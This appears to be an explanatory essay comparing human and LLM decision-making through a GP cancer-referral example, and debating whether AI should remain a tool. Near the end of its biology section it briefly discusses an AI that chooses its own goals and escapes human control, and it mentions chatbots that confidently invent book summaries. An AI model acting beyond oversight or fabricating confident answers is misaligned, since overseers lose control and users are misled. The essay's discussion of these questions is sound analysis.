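# Do machines decide differently from living beings, and should AI therefore remain a tool for human judgement?

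## What a decision is in a brain and in a machine

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long asked whether machines decide the way living beings do. Since AI companies began to sell systems that act on their own, this has also become a question about design. Some writers hold that artificial systems decide by a process so unlike the human one that people should use AI only to inform their own judgement. Others think the difference will shrink, or that it has no bearing on who should decide, or that firms will hand decisions to machines anyway. The current dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that engineers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

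Psychologists use the word "decision" broadly. In *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, Myers, Interian and Moustafa (2022) describe decision-making as recognising the features of a situation, considering possible responses, carrying one out, observing the outcome and adjusting. This description doesn't specify what kind of thing is deciding, so it can be used to compare a person with a machine.

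A patient visits her GP (family doctor) with a changed bowel habit and some weight loss. The cause is probably harmless, but a UK doctor can send her for specialist investigation within two weeks. NICE, the national guidance body, sets the threshold for such a referral at a 3% risk of cancer. If her true risk is about 6%, should the doctor refer her?

### The referral in a doctor's head

A doctor starts with what she sees and hears, much of which never reaches the medical record. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed twelve articles on doctors' hunches about cancer. GPs described noticing how a patient sat or spoke, or a change in the patient's colour as they walked in. These cues were meaningful because the GPs remembered how the patient normally looked.

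Memory seems to enter the choice piece by piece. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a model in which a person retrieves one memory after another, updates the value of an option each time, and commits once the value reaches a threshold. In a brain-imaging experiment, activity in the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on, tracked how long participants took to choose between two familiar snacks. Patients with hippocampal damage had trouble with choices of this kind, yet compared numbers about as well as healthy people did. Fellows (2019), in *Remembering to choose the future*, likewise concludes that people need the hippocampus to assess options before a value-based choice. These experiments did not test medical decisions, such as whether to refer a patient, so applying the findings to medicine is a guess, though a reasonable one.

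Feeling also plays a part in decisions. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish GPs to fill in a questionnaire after each consultation, covering 1,487 patients in all. The doctors reported a sense of alarm in 22% of consultations and a sense of reassurance in 75%. Over the next six months, 52% of the patients who had caused alarm went on to outpatient services, compared with 32% of the others. Alarm also helped predict serious illness, since the odds of a new serious diagnosis within two months were about five times as high for patients who had caused it, after adjustment for age, symptoms and other factors. But it was wrong most of the time, as only 12% of these patients received such a diagnosis in that time. Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe a gut feeling as a rapid assessment of cues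 against the doctor's knowledge and experience. On that account, the feeling is one way the doctor weighs evidence.

How does a summing-up end in a choice? The best-known mathematical answer is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff built out of earlier random-walk models, as *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* recounts. It treats a choice between two options as a noisy running total. In the notation of Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*:

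$$dx = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the net evidence so far, $\mu$ (the drift) is the average rate at which evidence builds towards the correct option, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random jolts $dW$ that push $x$ up or down at each instant. The decision is made when $x$ first reaches $+z$ (the correct choice) or $-z$ (the wrong one). If $x$ starts at 0, the chance of an error is $1/(1+e^{2z\mu/\sigma^2})$ and the average decision time is $(z/\mu)\tanh(z\mu/\sigma^2)$.

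With the drift and the noise both set to 1, time measured in seconds, and the thresholds at $+1$ and $-1$, the decider errs 12% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Halving the thresholds raises the error rate to 27% and cuts the average time to 0.23 seconds. Moving them out to $\pm 1.5$ lowers the error rate to 5% but raises the average time to 1.36 seconds. The starting point also matters. With thresholds at $\pm 1$, a decider that starts halfway towards the wrong answer errs 36% of the time on the same evidence.

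Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, fitted this model to 37 students and 19 pathologists who judged whether images of single blood cells showed a cancerous type. When the experimenters cut the time limit from five seconds to one, the fitted thresholds fell in both groups. When a red dot, which was right 65% of the time, warned that the next cell was probably cancerous, the fitted starting point moved towards "cancerous" before the image appeared. The experts told the two kinds of cell apart better than the students did, but time pressure and the warning affected both groups in much the same way.

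According to *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models*, neurophysiologists have found evidence of accumulation-like processes in neurons that are critical to perceptual decisions, which gives the diffusion model some biological support. But *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* limits the model to fast two-way choices with average response times under about 1.5 seconds. A consultation lasts minutes, so it would be a mistake to treat the GP's whole referral as a single accumulation of evidence up to a boundary.

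What does carry over to the slower decision is the separation of evidence from readiness to act. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, showed 200 UK GPs written descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer and asked for both a judgement of risk and a likelihood of referral. Two doctors can agree on the risk and still part ways on the referral, because one of them needs a stronger signal before acting. In the group's earlier work, 165 GPs judged cases of two different cancers about a year apart. Their skill at telling which patients to refer in one study did not predict their skill in the other, but their general inclination to refer carried over substantially. (In the terms of the diffusion model, an inclination to refer looks more like a shifted starting point than like lower thresholds,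 which would speed up both answers alike.)

Values help to set that inclination. In the 2025 experiment, the strongest predictor of referral was how much a GP thought referring would benefit patients, even after the GP had seen an algorithm's estimate of the risk. In principle, one could calculate the cut-off by weighing missed cancers against needless referrals. If nothing else matters, a 3% cut-off makes sense when one missed cancer counts as about 32 times as bad as one needless referral, because 97 divided by 3 is roughly 32. Kostopoulou and colleagues doubt that GPs do this calculation. They think doctors store the gist of a risk ("this is high") and apply rules of thumb such as "better safe than sorry".

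### The same referral in a language-model agent

An LLM agent given the same case might have access to the patient's record, a cancer-risk calculator and the hospital's booking system. The agent consists of a neural network and ordinary software around it. The software first assembles one long text containing the operator's instructions, the record and a description of each program the agent may use.

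A tokeniser then cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. The cutting is mechanical, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "therapist" being split into "the" and "rapist". The patient's odd colour reaches the network only if somebody typed it into the record or gave a photograph to a model that accepts images.

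From these tokens, the network calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose the text so far ends with "the right course is to", and the network gives 80% to "refer", 15% to "test" and 5% to "wait". A draw with these weights would pick "refer" in about 80 of 100 runs on the same text. Engineers can shift the odds toward the likeliest tokens by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so "refer" rises to 96%, "test" falls to 3% and "wait" falls below 1%. If the software always takes the likeliest token, it picks "refer" every time.

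So far the system has only written words. To act, it writes the name of a program and the program's inputs in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the format, stops the text there, runs the program and adds the result to the text. Here, the network might write a request to the risk calculator with the patient's age, weight and symptoms. The calculator returns 6%, and the network computes its next probabilities from text that now includes that figure. It may then write a comparison of 6% with the 3% threshold, followed by a request to the booking system. The software runs that request and the referral is made.

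It is hard to say where in this sequence the decision falls. Recent models generate long stretches of working before they act, so a single referral may depend on thousands of draws. By the time the model generates the word "refer", the preceding paragraphs may have pushed that word's probability close to 100%. The draw that mattered may have come much earlier, at an unremarkable word that steered the working towards a referral.

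The agent and the doctor both gather evidence for a while and then stop. The diffusion model has an explicit stopping rule, but the agent need not have one. It stops gathering when the text it produces happens to be an action instead of another query. An operator can write "refer above 3%" into the instructions, and this will usually work, but the instruction is just more text that shifts the probabilities of what the agent produces. It becomes a hard barrier only if a programmer also builds the rule into the surrounding software, in which case ordinary code applies the threshold.

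### Material, process and behaviour

People who say that machines decide differently may be referring to the material, the process or the behaviour. The material does differ, since the doctor's brain is made of living cells and the agent runs on chips. The process, meaning the steps that lead from information to action, may also differ. So may the behaviour, meaning which choices are made, how often, and with what errors.

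Nobody disputes the difference in material, but it settles little by itself. People often confuse the other two differences, in the choices a system makes and in the process behind them. Choices are weak evidence about process, even in humans. Goldfarb and colleagues compared the diffusion model with the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence for each option accumulates separately at a constant rate, without noise. Both models reproduce key features of how people performed on the same task of judging moving dots. Yet the diffusion fits suggest that people were on average least cautious on the hardest versions of the task, while a fit of the accumulator model suggests that they were more cautious there. If two models can match the same human behaviour but imply different processes, then an LLM making the same referrals as a doctor would not show that it reached them the way she did.

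Different choices don't prove that the processes behind them differ either, because they may come from one process with different settings. Two GPs with brains of the same design can treat the same patient differently because one refers patients more readily.

LLMs behave measurably differently from people, at least on some tasks. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted the same model of risky choice to human participants and several LLMs. All the LLMs distorted probabilities more than the people did, treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely. Some LLMs were more cautious than the people, and others took more risks. Two LLMs chose almost deterministically, while the others' choices varied about as much as people's. Because the LLMs differed from one another, there is no single answer to how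 AI decides, even at the level of behaviour. These were 2025 models, and newer ones might give different results.

The claim that machines decide differently from living beings today is separate from the claim that they always must. Experiments on existing systems can provide direct evidence about the first claim. The second covers every machine that anyone could build, so establishing it would require a reason why some part of deciding is impossible for any machine, which no survey of current models could provide.

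Quattrociocchi and colleagues take a position between these two. They argue that more data and more parameters make an LLM's output more like a human's without changing the underlying computation. In their view, the difference is one of kind, and ever larger language models would not remove it. Their argument leaves open whether a machine of some other design could decide as humans do.

### Tools and agents

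The practical half of the dispute depends on another pair of terms. A map application works out a route and shows it to the driver, who may follow it or turn off to buy bread. A self-driving car can work out the same route with the same algorithm and then drive it. The application is a tool: it supplies information, predictions or options and leaves the choice and the action to a person. The car is an agent, since it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval at each step. The reference page on "tool AI" at LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps as his example. (Engineers also call the programs that an agent runs, such as the risk calculator above, its "tools". That is a separate use of the word.)

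Medicine already has tools of this kind. Researchers presented one cancer-risk algorithm to GPs as a decision aid that was "not intended to determine those decisions", as quoted in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*. Doctors did not simply obey such aids. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) showed 157 GPs an algorithm's risk score after the GPs had given their own view of each case. The GPs changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time and switched their decision entirely 3% of the time.

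Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who makes the choice and performs the act, and the inner process can be identical in both. An LLM that drafts a referral letter for a doctor to sign is a tool, but the same LLM with permission to send the letter is an agent. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that must ask before it books anything, or a doctor who signs whatever appears on the screen. That doctor shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice where one's own judgement would have been right, and her tool has in effect become an agent.

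### From a difference to a recommendation

The case for keeping AI a tool because it decides differently runs through five steps, though few of its defenders set them all out:

1. Machines decide by a different process from living beings.
2. They must do so, whatever their design.
3. So each is strong where the other is weak.
4. A person who uses the machine as a tool captures both sets of strengths.
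5. So people should build AI as a tool.

The links between these steps are weaker than they look. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 because, as already noted, an observation about present systems does not show what all possible systems are like. Someone who wants AI to be a tool only for now could skip step 2, but someone who thinks it should *remain* a tool needs step 2 or another lasting reason. Step 3 does not follow either, because two different processes can fail on the same patients, or one can be better at everything. Step 4 adds the assumption that the doctor can tell when to overrule the machine. Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires assuming that nothing else, such as speed or cost, outweighs the benefits of the partnership.

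In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) state steps 3 and 4 clearly. They credit humans with flexibility, empathy and intuition, and machines with consistent weighing of large amounts of data. In their example, which is close to the referral, AI processes CT scans and predicts disease, and the physician uses intuition and empathy to choose among the predictions. They expected this division of labour to last for decades because they thought general AI was far off. Their argument therefore depends on the limits of the machines of their time and does not need step 2.

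The main positions in the debate diverge at different steps. Those who hold that only living beings truly decide accept step 1 and try to supply what step 2 lacks. They often appeal to self-maintenance, the way an organism continually produces the parts that keep it in existence, and argue that only such a being has anything at stake in a choice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept step 1 for present LLMs and partly accept step 2, as far as their argument about scale supports it.

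Functionalists dispute step 2. They define a mental process by what it does, so it can occur in any material that can do the same thing. Some also question step 1, because reward learning in the brain resembles a method engineers use to train machines.

Advocates of AI as a tool defend steps 4 and 5, and many of them could drop the first two without weakening their case much. Karnofsky, for example, argued from the dangers of agents. Someone else might want a human to answer for every referral, however the machine arrives at its advice. Opponents who expect agents to replace tools can accept steps 1 to 3 and still reject step 5, because they think a system that acts will beat one that waits for approval, and that people will build it for that reason. Separately, anyone who finds a task on which the machine does better alone than with a doctor correcting it can challenge step 4.

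## The view that only living beings truly decide

The five-step case needs a reason why no machine could decide as living beings do. The most developed reason comes from biology, and its main defender is the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger. (Vatican documents on AI make a similar distinction on theological grounds.) In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms make and maintain themselves, so some things are good for them and others bad, and that they can set their own goals. He argues that algorithms don't make or maintain themselves, and that their goals come from whoever wrote, trained or runs them.

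On this view, a bacterium that swims towards sugar has made a choice, but the LLM agent that booked the cancer referral has not. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) define choice as selection from a repertoire of possible behaviours, shaped by the system's own internal organisation as well as its surroundings. In this sense, a system can choose without awareness or a nervous system.

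### Three differences between organisms and algorithms

Jaeger begins with self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which they do only in a tightly regulated chemical interior. The cell maintains that interior by moving nutrients in and waste out through a membrane, which its metabolism also makes. Each of these processes exists only because the others do. Biologists call this pattern organisational closure, and they are still studying it, as in Rubin, Roli and colleagues' *Genealogies of organizational closure* (2026). A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build the parts that channel its burning.

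A cell must work constantly to stay in this condition, and it dies if it stops. Jaeger considers staying alive its first goal, one that nobody gave it. An LLM, by contrast, has the task its engineers set, however broad. He thinks adding parameters and data would not change this, because the model lacks a particular kind of organisation. He grants that programs can imitate this organisation. Computer scientists have long been able to simulate self-reproducing structures, and some programs rewrite their own rules as they run. But he doubts that such a simulation would be a living agent, partly because of the way computers are built.

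Jaeger's second difference is embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one chip can run any program, but cells have no such division. DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy it, and the folding that makes those enzymes work isn't written in the DNA. One can store a program, erase it and reload it years later with no loss of performance, which nobody can do with a dead cell. In his view, a robot body doesn't remove this difference, because engineers still supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software.

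Some physicists would answer that every natural process is a computation, in which case a cell is just a complicated program. Jaeger replies that Alan Turing's theory of computation was a model of a person calculating by rote, and that a process isn't a computation just because a computer can approximate it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a simulated decision would be a real one. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers, and functionalists would say that a simulated decision is like the calculator.

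The third difference concerns the worlds in which organisms and algorithms operate. Jaeger borrows the terms "large world" and "small world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, goal and set of moves. Chess problems, for example, can be extremely hard, but it is always clear what counts as a move. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. A patient who tells her GP that she is tired and off her food may have cancer, or she may be grieving for her husband. The GP has to decide which kind of problem this is before a risk score is useful.

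Jaeger argues that an algorithm's whole world consists of its code, its data and the machine it runs on. This world may be vast, but its designers set its terms and the algorithm can never change them. He concludes that algorithms can outdo people at well-defined tasks but cannot compete with them at tasks that involve choosing goals, using common sense or coping with ambiguity.

### The regress about relevance

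The claim about ill-defined problems goes back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in the 1960s and 1970s attacked the AI of his day, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit facts and rules. He argued that such a program needs a rule to determine which facts matter. But that rule holds only in some circumstances, so the program needs a second rule to recognise those circumstances, a third to recognise when the second applies, and so on.

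The referral shows how quickly exceptions to a rule multiply. Suppose a programmer writes "treat weight loss as a warning sign". The rule should not apply if the patient is on a diet, but it should if she started the diet because eating had begun to hurt. The programmer can add each exception as it comes up, but there is always another, and the program cannot determine which exceptions are worth checking for this patient.

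Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the point from written rules to computation in general. They build on earlier work on relevance by one of the colleagues, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. They start by observing that the features that might matter in a real situation form an open-ended collection that nobody can write out as a mathematical set. The things that matter in different situations also have no shared property that would define them as a class. Treating the search for relevant features as an optimisation problem would not solve this, because the search would need its own list of candidates, and somebody or something would have to decide what belongs on it.

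Rules of thumb don't avoid this problem, they argue, because whoever applies one must already have recognised the situation as the kind in which it works. So picking out what is relevant can't itself be a computation, since it is the step that turns a vague situation into a problem definite enough to compute with.

On this view, organisms decide by setting competing strategies against each other, and evolution preserves the strategies that work. A bacterium may meet sugar and a toxin in the same place, which gives it reason both to approach and to retreat. It responds through an inherited mechanism, shaped by many generations of trial and error, rather than by consulting a rule about which matters more.

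This answer weakens the argument it is part of. In the bacterium, the regress ends at a mechanism that sorts the relevant from the irrelevant without looking anything up. Training an LLM also produces a mechanism that responds to some features of a text and ignores others, without a programmer writing rules for which, so it is unclear why the regress should stop in the bacterium but not in the LLM. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the engineers chose the format of the data and the measure of success, so the model's sorting serves their purposes. That is true, but it concerns where the purpose came from, and the regress was supposed to show something about what computation can do.

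The authors also hold algorithms to a much higher standard than organisms. They argue that no limited being could construct a universal formal theory of relevance. But organisms don't have such a theory either, and the authors say an organism's choices only have to be good enough. An algorithm's choices could meet that standard too.

Part of this argument is about how well AI performs, and that part is now out of date. In 2022 Roli and colleagues wrote that AI systems largely failed to deal with ambiguity, and they presented Dreyfus's problem as still a major obstacle. LLMs now routinely settle on the intended sense of an ambiguous word, and they answer questions about long documents without being told which passages are relevant. Dreyfus's argument still holds against the method he was attacking, which was to write down rules for what is relevant, but it doesn't show that a system trained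 on examples must fail.

This success hasn't shown that anything is relevant *to* the model. An LLM has learned from human writing what people treat as relevant. That may be enough for a cancer referral, since the relevant facts are the ones that bear on the patient's health and wishes. An LLM seems most likely to miss what matters for a patient when the case is unlike anything people have written about, and only tests on such cases could show how often this happens. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), Jaeger still treats the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a fundamental difference between living beings and AI.

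### The engine block and the coconut

Roli and colleagues give a more concrete argument, using an engine block as an example. It can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, weigh down papers, hold wine bottles in its cylinder bores, or crack a coconut on its corner. Nobody can deduce from its use as a paperweight that it also opens coconuts, because the first use depends on its weight and the second on a hard, sharp edge. They think this is true of objects in general, and that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, whether or not the number is infinite.

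Psychologists call such possibilities affordances, meaning what a thing offers to a creature with particular goals and abilities. The authors claim that organisms can discover new affordances and algorithms cannot, because an algorithm works with objects, properties and operations that someone fixed beforehand. A planning program could find the coconut trick if it were given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable, but then the programmer would have more or less supplied the answer.

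They next imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only the engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. It can move about at random and learn from what happens. Suppose it bumps into the block and registers "hard and sharp". It cannot tell that this discovery will be useful, whereas having just moved to the left will not. If opening the coconut takes several steps, and each is worthless until the last one succeeds, the robot has no rising score to guide its search and could succeed only by luck.

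This is a fair description of planning from hand-written facts and of blind trial and error, but roboticists have other methods. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) agrees that affordances depend on the agent's body as well as its surroundings, and concludes that a robot must learn them for itself by building an internal model of what its actions do to the world. Before moving, a robot with a good model of this kind could predict what would happen if it tried the coconut against the block. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) goes further and describes organisms themselves in computational terms. In that account, an organism infers several possible actions from limited sensory input and selects the one with the best combination of predicted usefulness and confidence. Neither work shows that a machine could find every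 use of an engine block, but no animal could either.

A current LLM, asked how to open a coconut with an engine block, would very likely suggest using the corner. But this would be weak evidence, because people have written a lot about improvised tools and the published example may well be in the training data. A fairer test would use an object and a goal that no text has paired, and have a robot carry out the solution.

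Roli and colleagues argue that even a network trained by machine learning has a fixed stock of concepts, implicit in the variables of its data and in the score its designers chose to maximise. They also deny that surprising behaviour proves anything, since a chess program can surprise its opponent with a move that follows strictly from the rules.

If these replies are accepted, almost no evidence could count against the claim. If whatever a program does was already implicit in its set-up, the robot could open coconuts in ways its makers had never thought of and still not count as discovering a use. The claim would then no longer predict that machines fail at anything. Jaeger and his co-authors plainly want it to predict failures, since they say that algorithms cannot improvise.

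Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does arises from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that this is an obscure way of talking about memory, and that LLMs have plenty of it in their weights and in the text they are working on. The commenter is right about the claim as written, because two models with different training can respond differently to the same prompt. But Roli and colleagues also meant an organisation that must keep rebuilding itself out of its own earlier states, which stored weights don't do. This dispute, too, therefore depends on whether self-maintenance affects how well a system decides.

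### Why consciousness is a separate question

Readers can easily take Jaeger's claim to be about consciousness, which other writers have also tied to biology. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. By following the rules, the man writes answers that Chinese speakers can't distinguish from a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and called this position biological naturalism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has recently defended a version in which consciousness probably depends on being alive, and he doubts that current kinds of AI will be conscious.

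Someone could accept all this and still let a machine make the referral. Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the room gives good answers, so the experiment can't show that they would be bad. Jaeger's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, since his bacterium chooses without it. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that consciousness may have evolved as an elaboration of basic agency, but they call this part of their account speculative.

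Feeling might still matter indirectly. The Spanish GPs' sense of alarm helped to predict serious disease, and perhaps no process without feeling would predict it as well. But that would be a finding about prediction, which researchers could check by comparing doctors with algorithms on the same patients.

### Whether having something at stake improves a decision

Jaeger claims that algorithms don't decide, because nothing is at stake for them, and also that there are things they can't do. Self-maintenance supports the first claim fairly directly, but that claim is largely about how to use the word "decide". The LLM agent makes decisions under the broad description that Myers and colleagues give but not under Jaeger's standard, and the patient gets the same appointment either way.

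Self-maintenance supports the second claim only if it makes decisions better. It isn't sufficient for good decisions, since a bacterium has its life at stake and can't read a blood test. Is it necessary? Jaeger and colleagues argue that motivation ultimately comes from fragility, and that a system which can't perish or suffer damage has no reason to do anything. This is a plausible account of why animals evolved to act, but the doctor's survival doesn't depend on the referral. Although her concern for patients may have grown out of drives that kept her ancestors alive, the referral is good if it fits this patient's risk and wishes. A personal stake can even make decisions worse, as when a doctor refers nearly everyone because she is afraid of complaints.

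Jaeger also accepts that the link between survival and behaviour has exceptions. Animals sacrifice themselves for their relatives, which he explains by the evolutionary benefit to shared genes. Some people take their own lives, which he thinks that explanation doesn't cover. If people can have goals that work against self-maintenance, it is harder to see why self-maintenance should be what makes them good at choosing among their goals.

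Jaeger's best reply concerns cases in which the goal itself is in doubt. A doctor may realise that an old man dreads the hospital more than the disease, and stop trying to maximise his chance of early diagnosis. A system whose goal is fixed from outside might keep booking tests. This is a real worry about narrow systems such as risk calculators. It is less clearly a worry about an LLM agent instructed to do what is best for the patient, because the agent can drop the tests and still be following its instructions. The agent can't revise that instruction on its own behalf, in Jaeger's sense, but most people would not want a doctor to feel free to revise it either.

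The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a more ambitious argument about what machines can't do. He used category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to argue that no computational model of a self-manufacturing system can be complete. A programmer can always extend the model to include a behaviour it left out, but the extended model will still lack some other behaviour. Roli and colleagues compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

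Even if Rosen was right, his result wouldn't show which behaviours the model fails to capture. Roli and colleagues themselves point out that number theory still works well for most purposes despite Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that the statements it can't handle rarely come up in practice, and that algorithms can likewise capture many aspects of what organisms do. Nothing in the argument suggests that referring a patient is among the exceptions. A machine doesn't need to reproduce everything a doctor might do to make this decision as well as she does.

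Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that machines can never match human intelligence because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that they show this to be impossible in practice, with current mathematics, but not logically impossible. Jaeger makes both kinds of claim. He says that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true agency, which is a claim of principle, but when he discusses what engineers might one day build, he mostly calls success extremely unlikely.

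### A machine that had to maintain itself

To satisfy Jaeger, a system would have to make its own working parts, and do so for goals of its own. A robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low would not qualify. Neither would a program that had to earn money to pay for its servers, since its owner could copy it, switch it off and start it again a year later. He says three things are missing: a computer architecture that could give rise to such goals, a way of computing that doesn't separate hardware from software, and materials far more adaptable than today's. He regards neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nervous tissue, as a tiny first step, and doubts that anyone will overcome these obstacles soon, if at all.

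But he doesn't say that only natural organisms could pass. He thinks living matter differs from non-living matter in how its processes are organised, not in what they are made of, and he predicts that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues are likewise open to robots built from living cells. Some chemists are trying to produce lifelike organisation without biology. *A Matter of Time* (2026) cites work by Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025) on self-reproduction in synthetic cells that contain no biological material. Reproduction alone wouldn't meet Jaeger's standard, which also requires the parts of the cell to keep producing one another, but it is a step towards it.

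So any difference in kind is between organisms and algorithms, and an artificial thing could in principle belong with the organisms. Even if Jaeger's argument is entirely sound, it therefore doesn't establish step 2 of the five-step case, that machines must decide differently whatever their design. It would still apply to anything that runs on an ordinary digital computer, including the AI that companies sell today. That may be enough for someone deciding what to do about those products.

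But a machine that passed the test would be a poor choice to make referrals. Roli and colleagues warn that an AI able to choose its own goals would by definition not share ours, and that people might be unable to control it. A patient has no reason to want her doctor's software to care about its own survival. Having something of its own at stake may make a being a true decider, but it does not qualify that being to decide for other people.

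Jaeger nevertheless concludes that people should treat algorithms as tools. He suggests the name "intelligence augmentation" for the useful ones, and asks why anyone would hand agency over to a machine that has none. But his sense of "tool" is broader than the one in "tool AI". By his definition, a self-driving car is a tool because it drives on someone's behalf, and so is an LLM agent that books referrals without asking anyone. His definition therefore doesn't settle whether a hospital should require a doctor's approval before the agent books a referral.

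He also thinks a runaway AI is extremely unlikely, partly because he expects algorithms to keep relying on people to act on their outputs. The booking agent already acts without that help, and it could send the wrong patient for a colonoscopy whether or not it has goals of its own. His argument has some practical force on the question of responsibility. If the agent can't answer for a referral, the hospital that let it make the booking must. But a hospital could accept that responsibility and still switch off the approval step.

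## The view that present AI judges by a different process

Someone who rejects Jaeger's biology can still think that today's AI systems reach their judgements quite differently from us. In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows exactly how a diagnosis usually sounds. Most patients would lose faith in this doctor if they found out, and Quattrociocchi thinks an LLM is in the doctor's position.

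This claim is narrower than Jaeger's, because it concerns only how LLMs work now. New systems can therefore make it out of date.

### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each, where an LLM does something different. The grounding fault is that people start from sights, sounds and social signals, whereas an LLM starts from text. Given only a transcript, an LLM may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, when anyone in the room would have heard a threat. The next, the parsing fault, is that people perceive a situation as already organised into objects, people and intentions, while an LLM's software cuts a string of characters into tokens. If the cut mishandles a prefix such as "un-", the model may miss a negation.

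The experience fault is a difference in what people and LLMs draw on. People remember particular events, and from early childhood they expect objects to be solid and other people to have beliefs of their own. An LLM has learned how words go together, so it may accept a physical impossibility if enough people have written about such things. The motivation fault is that people have emotions and goals that help them judge what matters, while an LLM computes without wanting anything. Training on human feedback makes it behave as if it had preferences, sometimes with strange results. The paper cites a finding that models objected to harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose.

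A medical case illustrates the causality fault. Suppose a man with a slowly bleeding bowel tumour takes iron tablets. His blood count may recover while the tumour keeps growing. A doctor who knows why the count fell won't be reassured by the recovery, but a system that has only learned that normal counts go with healthy bowels might classify his bowel as healthy. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think LLMs rely on such correlations, and they cite studies in which models did substantially worse on unseen or hypothetical causal relationships.

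Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. A person can notice that she is unsure and hold back. An LLM, on this account, must always produce something, and when it produces "I'm not sure", the phrase is just another probable output and reflects no internal measure of doubt. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions chatbots that confidently summarise books that don't exist. The last fault line is value. A doctor's judgement reflects what she cares about, and if she wrongly sends a patient home, she has to live with the mistake. An LLM that gives the same advice loses nothing, and if challenged it can only generate more text.

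Some proponents of this view call the resulting danger "epistemia". A plausible answer replaces evaluation, and the user feels that he knows something nobody has checked. They think this happens even when the answer is right.

### The news-site experiment

Quattrociocchi's group has also looked for the difference experimentally. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six LLMs the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert raters consider criteria such as corrections policy and openness about ownership. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

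The LLMs identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones, and the two worst, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models made more of these errors on reliable right-leaning sites than on others. The researchers suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models treat legitimate right-leaning journalism as questionable when it shares some of that vocabulary. They don't attribute the errors to partisanship.

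In a more direct test of the process, the researchers gave the models only a site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which coin-flipping would get about 0.5 here, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. So these models could get most of their right answers without reading the page. That looks more like recalling a reputation than evaluating a source, but people also do this when they pick up a familiar newspaper and don't assess it from scratch.

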